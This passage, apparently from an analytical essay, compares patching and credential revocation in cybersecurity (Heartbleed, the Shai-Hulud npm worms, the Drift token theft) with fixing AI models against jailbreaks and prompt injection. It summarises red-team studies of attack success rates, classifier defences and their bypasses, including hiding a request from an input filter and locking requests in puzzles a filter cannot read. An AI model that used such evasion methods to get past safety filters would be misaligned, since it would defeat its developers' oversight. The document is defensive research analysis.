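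Attackers have become much faster. The worms described here all arrived after the patch, 16 days later for Code Red and about two months later for WannaCry. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates that the mean time from a patch's release to the first exploitation was −7 days in 2025, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch was available. The figure was 63 days in 2018 and −1 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A few flaws that attackers used in secret for months could lower such a mean considerably. But a different measure, the median time before a flaw entered CISA's catalogue, also fell, from 8.5 days to five, according to Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*.

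These averages include only flaws that somebody exploited, which Rapid7 puts at 0.8% of the flaws disclosed in 2025, up from less than 0.1% in 2022. The first use of a flaw also differs from a wave of attacks. When attackers found a fault in Microsoft's SharePoint software in 2025, at least two groups exploited it before the patches came out in late July, and three more did so afterwards. A patch released at that stage came too late for the earliest victims, but it could still protect machines from later groups if the machines' owners installed it in time.

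## What does revoking access change?

NotPetya reached fully patched computers with stolen login details, which a patch does not cancel. Against an attack like this, defenders have to revoke the credential, such as a password, key or token. Revoking it reshapes the deployment network without shrinking it, as in the star of ten systems. How much this helps depends on whether attackers can find another edge.

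### Cutting edges at random and cutting off hubs

Suppose defenders cut a random share f of the edges. An infection can now cross an edge only if the edge survived, which has probability 1 − f, and would have transmitted the infection anyway, which has probability T. The transmissibility therefore falls to T(1 − f), and Newman's formulas apply with this value in place of T. An epidemic is impossible once T(1 − f) is below the threshold T_c. Since R₀ = T/T_c, defenders need

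f > 1 − 1/R₀,

which is the formula for herd immunity, with edges in place of people. In the Poisson network with mean degree 3, where the threshold is 1/3, cutting a quarter of the edges lowers T from 0.4 to 0.3 and so prevents an epidemic.

Cutting off a few highly privileged accounts is like removing hubs from a network. In the earlier network, 90% of nodes have two edges, 10% are hubs with twelve, and the threshold is 0.2. Hubs have 40% of the edge ends, so if defenders cut every edge that touches a hub, only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of edges remain. When an ordinary node is infected through one edge, its other edge is then intact only 60% of the time. Each case therefore leads to at most 0.6 new ones on average, and even an attack that always transmits dies out. If defenders cut the same 64% of edges at random, an attack with T = 0.8 would still have a transmissibility of 0.29, which is above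 the threshold. Stopping it with random cuts would require removing more than 75% of edges.

Both calculations assume that each edge depends on a single credential. If every channel accepts any one of three credentials, revoking a random 90% of credentials closes only about 73% of the channels (0.9³). The calculations also assume that a closed channel stays closed, but some credentials let their holder create new channels.

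### Heartbleed's exposed keys

Heartbleed, which became public in April 2014, was a fault in OpenSSL that let anyone read parts of a server's memory. Those parts could include the private key that a website uses to prove its identity. Installing the patch stopped further leaks, but anyone who had already copied the key could still impersonate the site. To prevent that, the owner had to create a new key, obtain a new certificate for it and revoke the old certificate.

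*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) found that 73% of the vulnerable popular sites in its sample installed the patch, but only 10% replaced their certificates within a month. Of those that did, 14% kept the same private key and so gained nothing from the replacement. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (Zhang et al., 2014) found somewhat more activity. Three weeks after the announcement, owners had replaced 27% of vulnerable certificates and revoked 13%.

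Patching therefore greatly reduced the number of servers that could leak keys, but left most of the edges that a stolen key would open in place. Nobody knows how many keys attackers had copied. This uncertainty is typical of stolen credentials, because a key looks the same to its owner after it has been copied.

### The Shai-Hulud worms

Shai-Hulud is a family of worms that spread through npm, a GitHub-owned registry from which JavaScript programmers download packages of ready-made code. When someone installs an infected package, the worm searches their machine for credentials. If it finds a token that can publish to npm, it releases infected versions of the other packages the token can publish, and spreads to anyone who installs them.

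This network has two kinds of edge. Packages infect machines when people install them, and machines infect packages through their stored publishing credentials. Deleting infected versions from the registry cuts edges from packages to machines, and revoking tokens cuts edges from machines to packages.

The table lists the main waves and the two times npm cancelled a whole class of tokens. The September 2025 count comes from CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), and the November count comes from Datadog Security Labs. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted the packages in the waves from April to June 2026, and Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* covers August.

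| Date | Event | Packages infected | Access that attackers used or npm withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | First wave | Over 500 | Maintainers' accounts |
| 24 November 2025 | Second wave | 796 | A flaw in a build system, then stored tokens |
| 9 December 2025 | Cancellation | | All long-lived "classic" tokens |
| 22 and 29 April 2026 | Two small waves | 1 and 4 | Stolen credentials, combined in one case with a build system that had overly broad publishing rights |
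| 11 May 2026 | TanStack wave | 169 | Temporary publishing rights, taken from a build system |
| 19 May 2026 | AntV wave | 323 | One maintainer's account |
| 19 May 2026 | Cancellation | | All publishing tokens that skip two-factor checks |
| 1 June 2026 | Red Hat wave | At least 32 | An employee's GitHub account, then a build system |
| 4 August 2026 | ChainDrop | Over 400 | A maintainer's account and stolen npm credentials |

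The number of infected packages does not decline steadily, but it is a poor measure of the number of victims. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) reports that two packages caused more than 60% of infections in November. A wave that infects few packages can still reach many machines if those packages are popular.

### From the first theft to the December cancellation

The September wave began with credentials that no one had revoked. Wiz, a cloud security company, traces it to GitHub tokens stolen in a late-August attack. ramimac.me's *Shai-Hulud* (2025) adds that the attacker used npm tokens from that theft and others stolen from the worm's early victims.

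CISA told organisations to replace all their developers' credentials immediately, but each organisation had to do this for itself. GitHub could act on the whole registry. In *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), GitHub said it would restrict publishing to three methods: publishing by hand with two-factor authentication, tokens that expire after seven days, and trusted publishing, in which a project's build system identifies itself to npm without a stored token. Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a physical security key, so a thief with only a token cannot pass it.

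GitHub planned to cancel classic tokens on 19 November (*npm security update*, 2025) but did not do so until 9 December, and the second wave struck in between. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido told IT Pro that the attacker had "seized the moment for one more hit" before the deadline. Keeping to the original date might have limited the spread, since any classic tokens the worm found would have been useless. It might not have prevented the wave, because the attacker got in through a flaw in a build system and npm's newer tokens could also publish packages.

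By 9:30 on the morning of the outbreak, PostHog, one of the first companies affected, had deleted its infected packages and revoked the tokens behind them. Datadog saw no newly infected package after six that evening. New infections fell sharply, so cutting both kinds of edge stopped the main outbreak.

The stolen credentials remained useful for much longer. About a week after the outbreak, Wiz found that more than 60% of the leaked npm tokens still worked. By 28 December, fewer than 10% did, or about a dozen tokens, according to Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0*. The December cancellation came between the two measurements and probably accounts for much of the fall. By then, fewer than 5% of the GitHub tokens still worked, compared with about half of the leaked cloud credentials. More than 200 keys to AI services such as OpenAI's and Gemini also still worked. A registry can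 cancel every token of a given type in a day, whereas companies usually have to find and replace their own cloud keys without breaking whatever depends on them.

At least one thief seems to have used the delay. On 25 December Trust Wallet, which makes software for storing cryptocurrency, reported that a malicious update to its browser extension had led to thefts of $7 million. Wiz had found the credentials for publishing the extension in Google's store among the data leaked in November, and Trust Wallet later said it had "high confidence" that the two incidents were related. The cleanup had closed most of the routes through npm, but this attack went through Google's store.

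Deleting infected packages also left copies in other places. For a month after the outbreak, Wiz saw 100 to 200 new leaks of stolen data a day, more than 90% of them from an infected extension for code editors. The extension's registry had already withdrawn the infected version and gone back to the previous one. This prevented new installations of the infected version, but editors that already had it kept it because its version number was higher. On 24 December the extension's developers released a clean version with an even higher number. Editors installed it automatically, and within five days the leaks had dropped to a handful.

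### Short-lived tokens and fast worms

GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) describes rules that gave developers two hours of access after they logged in and required a two-factor check to publish. Automated systems cannot pass such a check, so npm still let their owners create tokens that skipped it and lasted up to 90 days.

An expiry date works well against thieves who save tokens for later. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) warned that attackers could use hoarded tokens to start a new campaign weeks or months after stealing them. An expiry date does much less against the worm itself. The formula for transmissibility from the first section, T = 1 − e^(−rτ), also applies to a token that works for a time τ and is used by the worm at rate r. If the worm takes six minutes on average to use a token, then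 r is ten per hour, and even a two-hour token gives a T of almost 1. A developer's login therefore resists the worm because of the two-factor check, which the 90-day tokens lacked.

### Publishing without a stored token

Trusted publishing was meant to remove this weakness. npm gives the build system a temporary credential for each release, so there is no stored token to steal. On 11 May 2026 attackers got their code running inside the build system of TanStack, a popular set of tools for building websites. When a maintainer made a routine change eight hours later, the code took the temporary credential and used it to publish. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers released 84 malicious versions in six minutes. TanStack's account, reproduced in traeai's *Postmortem*, confirms that they stole no npm tokens.

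The infected packages even carried valid certificates of origin. These correctly listed TanStack's build system as the source, but could not show that someone else's code was running inside that system.

The November and May waves both began with a flaw in a build system, as PostHog confirmed for November. Unit 42 and Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* therefore overstate the change when they describe the May wave as the first that did not begin with a stolen credential. The attackers used stored tokens to publish in November, but by May they could get publishing rights without them.

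Only the worm's method of entry was new. By the end of the day it had spread from TanStack's 42 packages to 169, and Unit 42 attributes this growth to credentials stolen from later victims. Akamai found that the worm could also take temporary credentials from those victims' build systems. Storing fewer tokens would probably have reduced the number of infected packages, but it would not have prevented the attack on TanStack.

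Eight days later, attackers returned to the older method. They took over one maintainer's npm account and published infected versions of 323 packages in about an hour. The same day, according to VPNCentral's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack*, npm cancelled every publishing token that skipped two-factor checks.

The next wave did not need such a token. On 1 June attackers used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to insert code into the company's projects and trigger its build systems, which published the infected packages through trusted publishing. Revocation may have moved the attack to another edge, but the attackers might well have chosen the same route if the old tokens had still worked. Attackers had used build systems before the revocation, and someone had released the worm's source code, including the tools for this method, on 12 May.

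Attacks using stolen npm credentials then resumed in August, when the ChainDrop worm started from the maintainer of keyv, a package with over 600 million downloads a month, and used such credentials to infect the maintainer's other packages. Elastic put the combined downloads of the affected packages at over 1.3 billion a month, while Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reported more than two billion. An account with this much reach is a hub in the sense of the earlier example.

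The May cancellation destroyed the existing tokens that skipped two-factor checks, but maintainers could create new ones, and people who relied on automated publishing had good reason to. Until the end of July, a thief with one of these tokens could also use it to create more tokens or add a maintainer to the account, so revoking the stolen token did not necessarily shut the thief out. GitHub then removed those abilities, and it plans to stop such tokens from publishing directly in January 2027 (*Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens*, 2026). That change would permanently remove the edge from the network, whereas cancelling tokens in May was like cleaning a computer without patching it, since the same weakness could return as soon as someone made a new token.

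Old versions of the worm can also still get through. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that a known version turned up in four npm releases in September after an absence of 111 days. By October, the technology writer Rod Trent was calling such worms routine (*Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, 2026).

### Missing one credential

An epidemic stops once enough edges are gone, even if many remain, but a thief who wants to get into one particular company needs only one working credential.

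The May wave reached Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, on 11 May. The company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) explains that it replaced all the credentials it believed were affected, but missed one. Three days later an attacker used that credential to copy all of the company's code repositories, then demanded a ransom, which Grafana refused to pay. Such an oversight is easy to make. If a company has leaked 20 credentials and has a 95% chance of replacing each, it will miss at least one 64% of the time.

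Revoking a credential could also do damage. The May worm checked every minute whether a stolen GitHub token still worked and deleted the user's files if it did not. Users therefore had to remove the worm or isolate the machine before revoking the token, which gave the thief more time to use it.

### Cutting the routes from packages to machines

Since the spring waves, GitHub has also tried to cut the edges from packages to machines. Version 12 of npm no longer runs a package's installation scripts unless the user approves them. This would have blocked most of the November wave, since 99% of the infections Wiz examined came from such a script. However, the change protects only people who use the new version, and an attacker can still put malicious code in the part of a package that runs after installation.

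Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, now waits until a release is three days old before proposing it. Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis* reports that when the November wave infected 17 of Postman's packages, the infected versions were available for only about six hours. A project that waited three days would not have installed them. The delay works only if somebody else finds the infection first, so it would protect less well against a worm that stayed hidden for longer. Security updates are exempt because delaying them would leave known faults unfixed.

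GitHub has also added protection for hubs. If the owner of a high-impact npm account changes its email address or uses a recovery code, the account cannot publish for 72 hours. Maintainers can also choose staged publishing, which holds each new version until a person approves it with a two-factor check. An attacker who controls the build system can still prepare an infected release but cannot publish it without that approval. Staged publishing addresses the route used against TanStack more directly than cancelling tokens does, but it is optional and depends on the maintainer noticing that something is wrong.

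### The Drift chatbot's tokens

AI assistants often need access to a company's email, documents or customer records, and the firm that runs the assistant may be a hub that holds access tokens for hundreds of customers. Drift, a sales chatbot owned by Salesloft, was such a hub. In August 2025 attackers stole the tokens that connected it to its customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales and customer records. The tokens opened the accounts directly, so the attackers did not need to trick the chatbot.

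*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2025) dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. Google estimated that they could have affected more than 700 organisations. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce. Google later found that the attackers had also used Drift tokens to read email in a small number of Google Workspace accounts, and revoked those tokens.

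Cutting off the hub closed hundreds of routes at once, which no single customer could have done. But the attackers had already taken the data and had been searching it for more credentials. Cloudflare, one of the customers, found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen records and replaced them all, although it had seen no sign that anyone had used them.

According to the attackers, at least one Drift customer did not revoke its stolen secrets in time. In November 2025 Salesforce revoked the tokens of another connected company, Gainsight, after unusual activity that Google said might have affected more than 200 Salesforce customers. The hacking group ShinyHunters told the news site BleepingComputer that it had got into Gainsight with secrets stolen through Drift.

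## Does fixing a model against known attacks remove its weaknesses or move them?

Revoking a token closes a channel between systems without changing the systems, whereas updating an AI model leaves the channels open and changes which attacks still work on the systems (the residual attack set). Developers usually summarise that set as an attack success rate. A fall in the rate shows that fewer of the tested attacks work, but the ones that still work may be new or left over from before the update.

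### How far each kind of fix reaches

The narrowest fix is to block known prompts. A blocklist stops copies and perhaps close rewordings, so it works best when many attackers copy from a few sources. It does little against someone willing to look for a new prompt. *JevBreak* attacked one OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, through two interfaces. When attacks tuned for the first interface were replayed on the second, 28% reached their target. Searching for new attacks on the second interface succeeded 76.5% of the time. A developer who had tested the second interface only with the old attacks would have measured a success rate little more than a third as high.

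Old prompts can also work on new models. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* reports that 11 jailbreaks already in the company's catalogue worked on Anthropic's Fable 5 within hours of its release. 0DIN sells security services, so it has an interest in such findings.

Developers can also train the model further on attacks they have collected, hoping it will learn to resist the strategy behind each attack as well as its wording. However, a model can resist one strategy almost completely and remain highly vulnerable to another. In *JevBreak*, one fixed text changed gpt-6-luna's answer to the attacker's choice on 1.2% of attempts, and another did so on 68.2%. A developer who trained and tested only against attacks like the first would think the model was nearly immune.

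Another option is to put filters around the model. A filter is usually a separate, smaller model that reads the prompt, the answer or both, and blocks the exchange if it looks harmful. Companies tend to train filters on a subject, such as biological weapons, so a filter can catch an unfamiliar attack on that subject but gives no protection on others. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes this effect on one model tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Davies's team needed about five hours to jailbreak the model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful subjects.

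Finally, a company can replace the model. A new model differs from the old one everywhere, including in ways nobody intended, so its weaknesses may well be elsewhere. *JevBreak* compared seven systems from different suppliers on 641 cases that all of them got right without an attack. Under attack, every case failed on at least one system, but only 72 failed on all seven.

### One upgrade, 981 cases

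*JevBreak* is about decision models, which choose an answer from a fixed list, such as the team that should handle a complaint. The attacker can add text to the evidence to try to get one particular wrong answer. The upgrade mentioned in the first section was to a model called JEV. The researchers ran the same automated search against the old and new versions, with at most 256 queries per target. Both versions answered correctly in 981 cases when nobody attacked them.

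| | New version failed | New version held | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version failed | 251 | 107 | 358 |
| Old version held | 57 | 566 | 623 |
| Total | 308 | 673 | 981 |

Fewer attacks worked after the upgrade. Failures fell from 358 (36.5% of cases) to 308 (31.4%), because 107 of the earlier failures no longer occurred but 57 new ones appeared. The new failures were concentrated in one task, assigning companies to industries, so a customer who used JEV only for that task may have been worse off.

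The two totals, 358 successful attacks before and 308 afterwards, aren't enough to work this out. All 308 could be left over from the old version, or all could be new, since the old version had held in 623 cases where the new one might fail. To find out, a tester has to run the same cases on both versions and compare the results case by case.

Both versions failed on 251 cases, so 70% of the old version's 358 failures remained after the upgrade. If the two versions' failures had been unrelated, only about 112 cases would have failed on both (358 × 308 / 981).

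To check whether the overall improvement could be luck, the researchers used McNemar's test, which ignores the cases where both versions did the same. If neither version were more robust, the 164 cases that changed should split about evenly. The test statistic is

(107 − 57)² / (107 + 57) = 15.2,

and chance would produce a value this large only about once in 10,000 times if the cases were independent. They aren't quite, because the researchers took all the cases from 240 texts and attacked most texts several times with different targets. The evidence for an improvement is therefore good but not as strong as that figure suggests.

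The 57 new failures are less certain. The search ran separately on each version, so some of the 57 may be old weaknesses that the first search missed. Running the search twice on the same version would show how often it misses weaknesses. *JevBreak* also doesn't describe the upgrade as a response to attacks, so we can't assume that the new failures were side effects of a security fix.

Developers often test a new model on a saved collection of attacks that beat the old one. Here, that collection would be the 358 cases in the table's first row. Failures would appear to fall by 30% when they really fell by 14%, because the test would miss all 57 new failures that the case-by-case method found.

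### Three models with different weak points

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, compared the Anthropic models Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. An attacking AI model tried to get each one to fulfil 7,826 harmful requests on 55 subjects. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

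All three models faced two types of attack, totaling 15,652 attempts per model. In adaptive search, the attacker revises its prompt in response to the model's answers. In one-shot persuasion, the attacker gets a single try and no feedback.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both types together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Adaptive search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
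| Attempts that got any answer | 91% | 56% | 76% |
| Adaptive search, answered attempts only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| One-shot persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Attackers therefore succeeded about half as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8, but three times as often against the newest model as against Fable 5. Older attacks that apply a fixed template to a request had almost stopped working. In nearly 47,000 attempts on each model, they succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 times against Fable 5 (0.04%). Franco credits safety training, but the study includes no older model for comparison and did not test these attacks on Fable 5.1.

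The weak points of the three models barely overlapped. On requests to develop software exploits, 21.9% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and none against either Fable model. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%. Fable 5 was the most robust model overall but the worst of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. The exception was child safety, where Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were both relatively weak. Under adaptive search, the success rate of child safety attacks fell from 10.2% against Fable 5 to 5.5% against Fable 5.1, even though Fable 5.1's overall success rate was three times as high.

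The comparison between the two Fable models has an important flaw, because Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the others and used a newer attacking model. A better attacker would succeed more often even if the model were no weaker. Franco replies that a better attacker should have raised the rates for both types of attack by similar amounts, whereas the rise was far greater for persuasion, and that it should not have made child safety look better. These points are partly convincing, but an attacker that had mainly become more persuasive would produce much the same pattern. Franco accepts that the size of the difference is uncertain and defends only its direction. Franco has not retested Fable 5 with the newer attacker, which would settle the matter.

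Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced the same attacker, so that comparison is sounder. Fable 5 gave no answer to 44% of the attempts. When it did answer, adaptive search succeeded almost as often as it did against Opus 4.8, as the bottom half of the table shows. Much of Fable 5's advantage against adaptive search therefore came from replying less often, which protects people from harmful answers but is different from being harder to fool. Against persuasion, Fable 5 did better even among the attempts it answered.

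Fable 5 comes out best however many of the five judges must agree to count a success, but the ranking of the other two models depends on that number. Opus 4.8 is the weakest if one or two judges are enough, and Fable 5.1 is the weakest if three or more must agree. The study left out the filters and monitoring that companies add to their products, so the success rates would probably be lower in practice.

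### When a larger collection of attacks gave a weaker agent

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reported that agents trained on more prompt injections ended up easier to hijack. The finding came from *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used two existing tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which train an attacking model by rewarding it for successful injections. They ran both tools against small AI agents on the same 560 practice tasks and kept every injection that worked.

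PISmith seemed much more effective than RL-Hammer against an agent built on the model Qwen3-4B. It broke 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the agent on each collection and tested both on 40 new tasks, using three attack methods that neither copy had been trained on. They repeated the experiment with a second model, Llama-8B, and with two kinds of training. Reinforcement learning rewards the agent for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. Supervised training has the agent copy what it would have done without the injection.

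| Agent and training | Injections in RL-Hammer's collection | Tasks hijacked afterwards, of 40 | Injections in PISmith's collection | Tasks hijacked afterwards, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 4,282 | 11 | 7,132 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 4,282 | 6 | 7,132 | 5 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement | 1,671 | 10 | 1,783 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 1,671 | 6 | 1,783 | 8 |

The table gives the result for whichever of the three attack methods did best. PISmith's collection was larger every time and produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons. The first difference is large, but the others are only one or two tasks. The two Llama-8B collections were also almost the same size, so we can learn little from them about the effect of having more attacks.

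The comparisons also do not show that the training did harm, because each is between two trained agents. According to Zorz, the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had succeeded on all of them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. Even the worse of the two trained agents resisted stronger attacks on 21 of those tasks.

He and colleagues think the larger collection helped less because it repeated the same few strategies in different words. To test this, they had a language model describe the strategy behind each successful injection, then reduced the descriptions to a small set of building blocks. A language model graded how well those blocks explained injections from another source, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If a tool keeps finding new strategies, this score should rise as its collection grows. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's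 stopped rising after the second of nine measurements. Both tools reward variety, but they measure it by differences in text, which an attacking model can produce without changing its strategy. *AutoPI* (2026), another study of automated attacks, notes that most earlier prompt injection tools were designed for success and efficiency, without variety as an explicit goal.

PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, adds a reward of

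a(1 − E),

where a is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it doesn't, and E is the score for how well the strategies already found explain it. A thousandth rewording of a familiar trick earns almost nothing from this reward. The score on Qwen3-4B then reached about 0.6. After training on the new collection, persistent attackers hijacked at most 10% of the 40 tasks on each of the three models tested this way. PIPETTE also trains the agent in a new way, so these figures alone do not tell us how much of the improvement came from variety.

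Training an agent to resist hijacking can make it less useful. Before training, the Llama-8B agent completed 40% of ordinary tasks that contained no attack. After supervised training, it completed only 15 to 16%, depending on the collection. Supervised training also gave it the lower hijacking rates in the table. An agent that often gives up is hard to hijack, much as a model that often doesn't reply is hard to jailbreak. PIPETTE avoided this loss of usefulness on Qwen3-4B, where the agent completed slightly more ordinary tasks after training than before.

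The best evidence that training can protect against unfamiliar attacks comes from a much larger model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training against an automated attacker and then testing with other attackers whose prompts were not used in training. Such an attacker supplied half of the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests and all of those in the tests with longer conversations. Astra did better than earlier models in both. Its resistance to indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell about eighteenfold. On a set of jailbreaks for cyber attacks, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives a refusal rate of 91.5%, compared with 59% for the previous model.

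OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the design of the fixed jailbreak tests favours the newer model. OpenAI explains that earlier GPT models score badly on these tests because its attackers wrote the prompts to beat those models. Like the first row of the JEV table, such a collection is good for showing which old weaknesses have gone but poor for finding new ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company also ran new rounds of automated attacks with its latest attackers, which is the right way to look for new weaknesses.

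### Filters that became harder to beat

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters trained on artificial examples that follow written rules about what a model may discuss, called a "constitution". *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that work on most harmful questions in a subject. These are more dangerous than a prompt that gets one bad answer, because someone building a weapon would need many answers.

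The previous generation of defenses used one filter on the user's prompt and another on the model's answer. Testers found two classes of attack that got through. One hid the request from the first filter, and the other produced answers that looked harmless without the question. Both worked because each filter checked only part of the conversation. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the prompt. This addresses both classes of attack without relying on a list of examples.

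The researchers then reduced the computation the system needed in two stages. First they added a small filter that checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger filter. In the final system, the first check is a probe, a very simple calculation on the protected model's internal activity. At each stage, testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a weakness as high-risk if it let testers get answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

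| System | Testers' queries | High-risk weaknesses found | Per million queries | Weaknesses that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk weakness, which is some of the strongest evidence that a fix can shrink the set of working attacks. The improvement did not come from refusing more often, since the final version flagged 0.05% of requests in a month of ordinary use, compared with 0.38% for the first published Constitutional Classifiers.

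However, these numbers are small. At the previous generation's rate, testers would find about 3.7 high-risk weaknesses in 198,000 queries on average, and about one time in eight they would find one or none by luck. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate, and that difference is less likely to be chance. The tests also differed, because the researchers changed the questions and the payments to testers, and the filters protected different models.

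Experts outside the paid testing programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools, so a zero in the last column does not mean that none existed.

The attacks that remain may also be less useful to an attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks of the kinds that had beaten the previous generation. Its score fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Counting both as successes would hide this loss. But the gap between the two scores worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find versions that do less damage to the model's abilities.

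A fix that only weakens an attack may also leave attackers with a version they can improve. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers built a system that improves attacks automatically and used it to turn a less effective jailbreak into a universal one. Anthropic then used the result to improve its filters.

### Has it become slower to break a model?

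AISI measures safeguards partly by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Davies compared two models released six months apart. Finding one took about ten minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold increase. The team had still jailbroken every model it had tested.

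Blocking a few well-known attacks could produce much of the increase from ten minutes to seven hours without affecting most other attacks. If the testers had tried attacks at random and a share p of them worked, they would have needed 1/p tries on average, so a 40-fold rise would mean that p had fallen to a fortieth of its earlier value. But they broke the first model with a public attack they already knew, so the ten minutes mostly measure how quickly they could use an existing method, while the seven hours include the work of finding a new one. On the other hand, Davies says that the testers' methods have improved along with the defences, which would make the safeguards look weaker than they would against the testers of six months earlier.

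Davies attributes the progress to deliberate investment in filters and training, not to the models becoming more intelligent. In a public competition, more capable models resisted attacks only slightly better. According to a summary of the talk, capability accounts for about 10% of the variation in robustness. If Davies is right, a more capable successor will not be much safer unless its developer keeps working on safeguards.

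The newest figures do not show a further rise in the time needed to find a jailbreak. In 2026 AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, and AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. We can't conclude that progress has stopped, because the six-hour figure is for cyber attacks and Davies did not say what kind of attack the seven-hour figure was for.

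OpenAI treats patching as a continuing cycle. According to its *GPT-5.6* system card, the company reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes it and tests again, and has used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Attackers can automate the search too. In February 2026, AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As such tools improve, the time a human expert needs to find a jailbreak will become a less useful measure.

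A model's weakness can also be measured by how much it costs to attack. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. Franco found that 2.72% of attempts on Fable 5 succeeded, but counted single harmful answers on a much wider range of subjects, so the two results are compatible. The improvements to the best two models make little difference to an attacker who can use any of the four.

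### Must a weaker filter leave gaps?

Theory also gives a reason to doubt that filters can block every attack. A filter checks everything that users send, so it has to use little compute. Anthropic's final system, for example, passes only about 5.5% of traffic to its larger filter. The model behind the filter can therefore do more computation than the filter, and an attacker may be able to exploit the difference.

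A filter much weaker than the model it protects cannot block every harmful request and also let every harmless one through. A user can lock a request in a cryptographic puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not. Until the puzzle is solved, a locked harmful request looks just like a locked harmless one, so the filter must either block both or let both through, in which case the model can unlock the harmful request and answer it. In 2025, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved a formal version of this for filters that read prompts. Under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, they showed that there are models no efficient filter of this kind can protect.

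The argument shows that gaps exist, but not how many there are or how hard they are to find. A filter could stop all but one in a million of the attacks that used to work and still be consistent with the theorem. The argument is therefore compatible with every improvement described above, and we can't use it to determine whether a particular fix shrinks the set of working attacks or replaces some with others.

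A developer may also accept blocking every message that the filter cannot read. Few people send an assistant locked puzzles, so this might wrongly refuse only a few requests. The theorem assumes that the model can solve the puzzle and will then comply with the hidden request. A real model may make mistakes in the process, as the lower science scores under attack suggest, or it may unlock the request and refuse it.

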